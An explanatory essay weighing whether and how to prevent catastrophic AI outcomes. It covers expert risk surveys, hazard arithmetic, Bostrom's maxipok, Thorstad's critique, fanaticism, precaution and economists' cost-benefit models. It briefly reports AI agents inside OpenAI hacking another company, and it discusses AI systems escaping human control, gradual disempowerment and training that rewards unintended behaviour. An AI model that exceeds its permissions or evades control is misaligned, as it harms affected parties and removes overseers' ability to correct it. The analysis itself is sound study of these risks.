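# Preventing the Worst AI Outcomes: Whether to Do It, How, and at What Cost

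## What preventing the worst AI outcomes means and what it can cost

Some researchers, company heads and politicians believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that the signers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies furthest ahead in developing AI. People who take the danger seriously mostly want someone to act before the harm occurs, because nobody could repair it afterwards. Their proposals range from safety research, to laws and pauses in development, to treaties backed by force. All of these require sacrifices,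 and the people who would make them disagree about whether the danger is real.

### The outcomes at issue

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI would not need malice to cause extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early essay by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, in which a very capable system wipes people out because it needs their resources for some other goal.

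Humanity could also survive but lose control of AI systems, so that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule them. This might happen suddenly, or it might happen slowly as people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any machine rebelling. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call the slow process gradual disempowerment. Irreversible tyranny differs from loss of control because the AI still obeys people. A small group uses it to watch and coerce everyone else so thoroughly that nobody can ever remove that group from power.

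These outcomes are permanent, unlike terrible harms that leave survivors able to rebuild. The word "catastrophe" obscures this difference because researchers use very different thresholds for it. One threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which the median expert gives a 62 percent chance by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and a summary by its research team, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, gives the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The Forecasting Research Institute also considers AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. A tenth is about 800 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, though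 nine in ten people would still be alive.

### Superintelligence, alignment and compute

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps design a better one, which then designs an even better one, with each round faster than the last.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and a system can score well in training for reasons nobody intended. Alignment guards against loss of control but does little against tyranny, since a tyrant's perfectly aligned AI does what the tyrant wants.

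Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a company dividing its compute among serving customers, building stronger models, and safety research. A chip can do only one of these at a time. Because compute is physical, outsiders may be able to detect and monitor it, so many proposals for restraint focus on it.

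As of autumn 2026, AI does a lot of work that used to need trained people. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that businesses let AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) answer email, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, though the agents still make mistakes. It also reports that about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked another company that summer. Klainerman reports that in September OpenAI claimed its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay institute's seven prize questions in mathematics, and that in October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts.

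Klainerman accepts that many of these results are correct but doubts that superintelligence is near. He argues that existing self-improving systems either work inside a framework that people designed or rewrite some of their own parts under human direction, and that none comes close to self-sustaining acceleration. They also optimize objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective would have produced calculus or the theory of evolution. This is a fair challenge to the fast route, but it applies much less to an AI that designs a virus or to people gradually handing economic decisions to AI, because neither requires a discovery on the scale of calculus.

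### Expected value and hazard

Most arguments about paying for prevention rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. But there is a 99 percent chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives, which is why some people distrust expected value calculations for rare, enormous events.

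Written generally, a measure is worth its cost C when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster without the measure, r is the fraction of that probability which the measure removes, and L is the loss if the disaster comes. Public argument is nearly all about p. But r matters exactly as much, and people know even less about it: Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys.

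A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards can be added across periods, but the sum overstates the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. (Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 0.99 gives nearly the same answer.) The gap between cumulative hazard and probability widens over time. Five years at the same monthly hazard give a cumulative hazard of 0.6 and a probability of about 45 percent.

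Gan separates two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given strength in use, and it grows with each month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. A pause temporarily stops the training or deployment of more capable models. It removes step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use keep adding state hazard. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of the most advanced capabilities without ending it. This spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard. Either approach is worthwhile only if someone uses the extra time to make the later models safer.

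### What people estimate the risk to be

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks how likely they think it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power about as lasting and severe. In the December 2024 round, not published until September 2026, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median a year earlier was 5 percent. Answers varied widely, with quartiles of 1 percent and 25 percent, according to the blogger Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they did.

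The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures. In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. It also asked them for estimates assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The medians without either assumption come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

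| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two surveys used different questions. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes a loss of control in which nobody dies. But killing a tenth of humanity is a lower bar than killing all of it, so part of the gap is probably disagreement.

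Individuals' estimates vary more widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, the L.A. Times reports. If the risk stays constant, 10 percent over a decade is a little under 0.09 percent a month. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, according to interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher, gives no number in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects older figures, from 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to under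 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field).

The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent. By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked researchers what worried them most, and 3 percent named an existential threat. That result is consistent with the surveys, since someone can put the risk at 10 percent and still worry more about something nearer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) polled 241 AI models, but it adds little because the models were trained on text that already included people's published estimates.

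These figures are judgments rather than measured frequencies, because nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences to count. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer of the field, calls 10 percent within a decade not unreasonable, but adds in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Experts' answers can also change greatly with the wording of the question. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts respondents gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of every occupation being automated only by 2098, though the two sound nearly alike. Their answers on extinction have varied less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four wordings in 2023 produced medians of 5 percent in three cases and 10 percent in the other.

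Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates already include the effect of prevention, so it would be unfair to cite them as evidence that prevention is unnecessary.

### What prevention can cost

The easiest cost to see is direct spending on salaries, inspectors, and compute that could have earned money. Governments often judge such spending by the value of a statistical life, the sum per life they use when deciding how much to spend on reducing small risks of death.

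Delay does more harm if AI is as useful as its builders hope. People go without better services, and some die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped find sooner. In Gan's model, one policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. The model's inputs are judgments, and it does not separately count the harm from delayed medicines.

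Rules reduce liberty because they need verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. For AI this could mean registers of who owns chips, inspections of data centres and limits on what researchers may publish. If dangerous models become cheap to train, the checks will have to cover smaller and smaller users.

Prevention can contribute to one of the outcomes it is meant to stop, because it gives power to whoever does the checking and to any company that holds one of a few licences. Doing nothing also carries risk. If progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

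Supporters of a ban, meaning a prohibition with no fixed end date that lifts only if stated conditions are met, must decide what to do about a country that refuses and keeps building. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wrote in 2023 that data centres breaking the limits should face air strikes, according to IBTimes Australia. Even without a war, a country that restrains itself can lose its lead. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. If the rival is less careful, the pause may have increased the danger.

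These costs lead some people to favour resilience, the capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harm, over preventing its cause.

### Two ways of being wrong

A society can restrain AI that would have done no lasting harm, and bear all these burdens for nothing, or it can allow AI that destroys the society. No policy rules out both errors while the probability of disaster is uncertain. A stricter rule makes the second error less likely but the first more likely.

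The usual argument for strict limits on AI is that people can recover from limits that turn out to be unnecessary, but not from extinction. That seems right for a two-year pause, at least for those who live through it. The argument is much weaker for a permanent surveillance state, or for a ban that can be lifted only under conditions nobody can ever meet, because a world that permanently gives up most of what AI could have offered may also have lost much of its potential. How strict the limits should be therefore depends on whether they can be reversed.

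A society may not be able to tell from experience which error it has made. A catastrophe it failed to prevent is obvious to any survivors, but successful prevention and a false alarm both end with no catastrophe. Programmers spent years repairing date code before 1 January 2000, and little broke. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

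### Whose lives count

The size of L, the loss, depends on a moral question that can't be settled by a survey. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only through its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people matter too, including people who will exist only if a certain choice is made. The two views often agree, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. But suppose a long pause would lower the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points and also delay cures, so that 200 million living people die who would otherwise have been saved. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk would save 160 million of them in expectation, fewer than the delay would kill, so the pause is worse on the person-affecting view if we count lives. If 100 billion people would live in later centuries provided humanity survives,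 the pause would save another 2 billion lives in expectation, which makes it much better on the impersonal view.

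## The rule of putting existential risk first

If a calculation counts the lives of possible future people, there can be enough of them to outweigh everything else. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based a rule on this idea. He argued that people who want to do good impartially should put reducing existential risk ahead of almost every other aim. Most of his critics also want to prevent extinction, but they dispute the calculations that put it ahead of everything else.

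### Four classes of catastrophe

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four kinds, based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. Maturity is the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. In human extinction, everyone dies before that stage. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach it, because civilization collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or stops advancing too early. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is irreparably bad, such as a hugely productive economy of machines that feel nothing. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later destroys them.

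Permanent stagnation is the class of existential catastrophe that poses a problem for anyone who wants to restrain AI. Suppose governments ban advanced AI forever, and without it humanity never comes near technological maturity. Even if everyone lived in peace and moderate comfort, the ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A permanent ban might not have this effect, since people might reach maturity more slowly by other means. But its supporters can't call it the safe choice merely because it wouldn't kill anyone.

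The same reasoning that counts against a permanent halt can favour an extremely long temporary one. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If a good future would last a billion years or more, a delay of 10 million years would lose at most 1 percent of it, which is no more than the gain from the lower risk. The answer may change if only people now alive count, a case Bostrom took up in 2026.

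### Maxipok and its arithmetic

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. It applies only to impartial efforts to do good, and he describes it as a rule of thumb at best, because people have other moral aims too.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what is at stake ignores space travel. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and he assumes that it can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^9 people in each of 10^7 centuries, or 10^16 lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^−8, would then save 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives in expectation. An improvement far too small for anyone to detect would therefore be worth as much as saving 100 million people. If humanity settles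 other star systems and minds can run on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives.

This arithmetic assumes that value adds up, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good. It also assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger. Most people who quote the figures don't discuss the second assumption, which is easier to dispute.

### Why high risk makes survival worth less

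Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument, including the use of expected value, and still rejects the conclusion. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, and in each century there is the same probability r that humanity dies out. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

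v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20 percent, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries. With r at 0.1 percent, it is worth 999 centuries.

Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If f is 10 percent, the risk this century falls from 20 to 18 percent. If humanity survives, it gets the century itself, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before the measure, worth 4v, for a total of 5v. The measure therefore raises the value of the future from 0.80 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v. The gain is 0.1v, which is f times v.

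The same result holds in general. The measure lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v/r, so the gain is f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a risk of 20 percent is worth as much as halving a risk of 2 percent, because a higher risk also makes the expected future shorter. Even a measure that removed all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century.

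One century of life for the entire human race is still enormously valuable, and a tenth of one would justify very large sacrifices. Thorstad doesn't deny this, but he disputes the claim that tiny reductions in risk beat everything else. If the model uses Bostrom's billion people per century and a risk of 20 percent, lowering this century's risk by his 10^−8 gains 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's own calculation.

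Part of the gap comes from which risk Bostrom's reduction applies to. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) objects to calculations that assume one generation can lower the total risk over the whole future by acting on the risk in its own century. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. Nobody has proposed a measure that would keep the risk that low.

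The model is crude, and Thorstad tries several changes that make it more favourable to Bostrom. He first lets value grow, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, or a hundred times as much. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v or 4.5v, respectively. If it is 0.2 percent, the same cut is worth 50v or 49,950v. Growth therefore produces astronomical values only if the risk is low. Thorstad also considers measures that lower the risk in every century by the same fraction. At 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Someone who expects the risk to stay high for ever has good reason to prevent disaster, but not much reason to think that prevention is vastly more important than every other cause.

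### The reply that the danger will pass

Few people who fear AI expect high risk for ever. They think humanity is going through a dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, and that those who get through it will be fairly safe. Thorstad adds this to the model. The perilous risk r lasts for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level. If S is the value of a future at the lower level, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

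fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v. Nearly all the value comes from the part after it, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the perilous risk is 20 percent.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 centuries of peril | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
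|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, with a long life to follow, the person should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, death is nearly certain whatever the person does, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk each century, its chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

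The risk might fall this far if humanity becomes wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support the reduction the argument needs. He grants that a united world would care about everyone's survival and not just that of one country's citizens. But two countries each already hold more than 15 percent of the world's population, so for them unity could raise the number of lives at stake less than sevenfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument. He reasons that people in rich societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more and more on safety. In his model, however, the risk comes from consumption, whereas the danger from artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens comes from new technology, and safety research can add to it. Ord, for example, opposes research into deflecting asteroids because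 the same methods could steer one towards the Earth.

Thorstad leaves the most important argument, that AI itself may end the time of perils, to a footnote. AI might do this, for example, by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. In the discussion under Harris (2023), *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, a reader, Larks, complained about this omission because AI seemed to be the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another, Wei Dai, argued that a technologically mature civilization would have no new inventions left to surprise it and could build defences against every known threat. A third, titotal, called it wishful thinking to expect AI to push all risks to almost zero forever, and pointed out that an AI which permanently halved a 20 percent risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

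Wei Dai's argument seems strong on unforeseen inventions but is weaker on whether the defences would stay in decent hands. A system that can watch for every threat for ever would also be very useful to a tyrant. Solving alignment once may not be enough either, if each new generation of AI can escape control. The argument therefore requires that humanity survive the arrival of superintelligence, and that everything else that could destroy humanity also become rare and stay rare.

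A defender of maxipok can answer that she doesn't need to be confident of any of this. Suppose she sees only a 1 percent chance that the danger ends with this century and that humanity then lasts ten million centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is then worth 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000,000v, or the value of 2,000 centuries. This is probably the best answer to Thorstad's model, but it multiplies a small probability by a vast value, and many philosophers distrust that step.

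### Tiny probabilities of vast value

With 10^52 lives at stake, a measure that lowers existential risk by one part in 10^20 saves 10^32 lives in expectation. Anyone who strictly maximizes expected value would have to abandon every hospital on Earth for it. They would also have to give their wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return, as long as the promised benefits are large enough to make up for how unlikely they are. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and most people take it as a sign that the theory is flawed.

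The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can tell whether a measure lowers extinction risk by one part in 10^20 or raises it by the same amount. Experts disagree even about whether asteroid deflection, which has a much larger effect, lowers or raises the risk.

One response is to put a ceiling on value, so that no payoff can compensate for a small enough probability. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, find the idea intuitive. They imagine a future of a hundred billion free and happy people, and doubt that anyone should swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better still. But they also describe problems with a ceiling. It makes the best choice today depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, or how well aliens live elsewhere, because their happiness uses up part of the room below the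 ceiling. And suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, even a minuscule chance of a vast hell outweighs all the good that humanity could achieve, and the theory implies that we should choose extinction.

Fanaticism is hard to accept, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that any theory that avoids it must accept something else that looks unreasonable. Suppose you are certain to get something good. Someone offers you a prize many times better in exchange for lowering your chance of getting it by a thousandth of its current value, and you accept. The offer is repeated, and each time it looks like an improvement. After 20,000 exchanges, you have about one chance in 500 million of an unimaginable prize, and you will almost certainly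 get nothing. To avoid this result, you must at some point turn down an enormous gain because of a trivial difference in probability, or else deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off.

For AI, the most convincing reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 percent, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, thinks that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget the ordinary safety rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. In expected value terms, a failure a thousand times worse has to be a thousand times less likely. Engineers apply this rule to aircraft, where it is not considered fanatical.

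One limit of the reply is that a single researcher or donor may change the risk by only a very small amount, although small contributions to a large common effort add up, unlike long shots at a miracle. A more serious limit for Bostrom is that the reply requires giving up the numbers that put existential risk first. If the case rests on 80 million expected lives, prevention has to compete with other ways of saving lives, so its cost matters.

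### A safer future that is worth less

MacAskill and Assadi have a different objection to maxipok. They argue that the rule depends only on whether humanity avoids catastrophe, not on how good the future is if it does. They don't object to caring about the very long term.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with engineered viruses. Governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce this century's extinction risk from 1 percent to zero. It would also entrench more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilization permanently 5 percent less valuable. If a future in which civilization survives without the world government is worth 1, the current prospect is worth 0.99, and the prospect with the world government is worth 0.95. Under maxipok, governments should still form it, because a 5 percent loss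 isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok would be a sound guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. Bostrom has suggested something like this, because any sufficiently good civilization might drift towards the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. A dictator who never ages could refuse to listen to moral arguments so that they can't change his mind. Groups with different values could divide up the resources of space, and the value of the future would then be proportional to the share that went to groups with better values. They also think values, institutions or the distribution of power are at least as likely to become fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct. If so, people can improve or damage the far future without changing the chance of catastrophe.

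A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarising the paper, answered that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules that people might realistically follow. That is fair, and it fits Bostrom's own description of maxipok. But maxipok may do badly on this test for AI, because many proposals for preventing catastrophe would increase safety by concentrating power, like the world government in the example. The rule is also odd in these cases because it puts a comfortable, permanently stagnant society in the same category as the death of everyone, although few people would be indifferent between them.

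### Precaution that forbids every option

The precautionary principle, familiar to lawyers and regulators, is a less mathematical relative of maxipok. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents.

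*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who forbids a new drug may protect some patients from side effects but leave others to die of the disease. A rule against any step that might cause harm forbids the drug, the ban on the drug and everything in between, so Sunstein calls the principle "paralyzing". Applied to AI, it would forbid releasing a powerful model, but also forbid a ban that could delay cures or start a conflict with a country that refuses to join.

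Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they attend to only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, tend to regard nature as benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They often focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, or overlook the regulation's side effects. It is easy to picture a death from an AI-designed virus as something AI did, while a death from a cancer that AI might have helped cure looks like the ordinary course of nature.

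In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) does defend taking precautions against worst-case scenarios when the possible outcomes are catastrophic. He gives several reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits come long after they leave office. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty.

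Expected value can't be calculated under that kind of uncertainty. One alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, presents AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for this rule. In a later paper, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein finds maximin tempting but sees serious problems with it. With AI, one difficulty is that extinction could result from building superintelligence, but also from banning it, through a war over enforcement or a pandemic that AI could have stopped. If both options have the same worst case, maximin can't choose between them, and people still have to ask which option is more likely to lead to it.

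Maxipok avoids Sunstein's paralysis because it compares the existential risk a precaution removes with the existential risk it creates. Suppose a ban would lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points but create a 6 percent chance that nobody ever lifts it and humanity stagnates for good. If those catastrophes don't overlap, maxipok rules out the ban, though a rule that counted only deaths would probably allow it. A credible way of ending the ban might reduce the 6 percent to 1, and then maxipok would favour the ban. The choice depends on whether the ban reduces the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of permanent stagnation, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either amount.

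## What economists calculate prevention is worth

Bostrom's rule relies on the value of people who may never be born. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and governments already spend money to protect living people from much smaller risks. Several economists have applied the usual methods for valuing such protection to AI. They mostly conclude that society spends far too little on prevention, though their estimates of what it is worth range from 1 percent of national income to almost all of it.

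### The price of a 1 percent risk of death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or what they must be paid to accept a slightly higher risk. Suppose each of 10,000 workers wants an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them that year. Together they want $10 million, and on average one of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use figures of about this size.

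Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million value of a life to AI. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Because the money protects all of a person's remaining life, people could pay it in instalments. If the danger falls within the next two decades, they would pay $5,000 a year, or somewhat more than 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). This amount is the most they should pay to remove the entire risk, and a measure that removes only part of it is worth proportionately less.

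Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans cut back economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. People also had a more direct motive to act in 2020, because staying at home immediately lowered their own risk of infection, whereas nobody can buy private protection from a superintelligence.

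### Jones's model and its answer

In Jones's model, society chooses what share of GDP to spend on safety each year until the danger arrives, ten years from now. Spending more means consuming less, but it lowers the risk of extinction. His risk function can be written as

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^z.

Here δ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and z is total spending in years of GDP. In the baseline, δ is 1 percent and both φ and ξ are one half. Unlimited spending would therefore leave a risk of 0.5 percent, and spending one year's GDP would leave 0.75 percent. Even though this baseline gives no weight to future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

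| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
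| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

Optimal spending is lower than the baseline both when spending is ineffective and when it is very effective, since in the second case society needs less of it. Optimal spending is zero if even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's model, that happens if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, or if either φ or ξ is a tenth instead of a half. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, and optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs but at least 1 percent in about two thirds, which is why he concludes that spending 1 percent a year is justified in most cases.

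These shares look too high by Jones's own accounting. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The equations in his March 2025 working paper seem to subtract only one year of spending from consumption but count ten years of spending toward reducing the risk. If all ten years are subtracted, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first dollar reduces the risk by an amount worth only about 42 cents. The answer is again 15.8 percent if the initial risk is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. That matches the latest AI Impacts median, though the AI Impacts estimate has no time limit.

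The result also depends on ξ, and nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP on AI safety would reduce the risk. In Jones's function, early spending is only modestly more useful than later spending. With his baseline numbers, the first $10 billion in the US would remove about 0.025 percent of the removable risk and save some 400 American lives in expectation. That seems very pessimistic for a small research field. If cheap and useful projects remain, the first few billion dollars are worth much more than this estimate, and the next trillion is probably worth much less per dollar. The model is therefore a weak guide to how large a safety budget should be, even if the simple calculation it started from gives a good reason to have one.

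### A budget for the US government

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from particular measures instead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Using these figures, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

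Shulman and Thornley's package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is still $646 billion.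 About four-fifths of it goes to Americans already alive, which is enough to exceed the cost even if nobody else is counted. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

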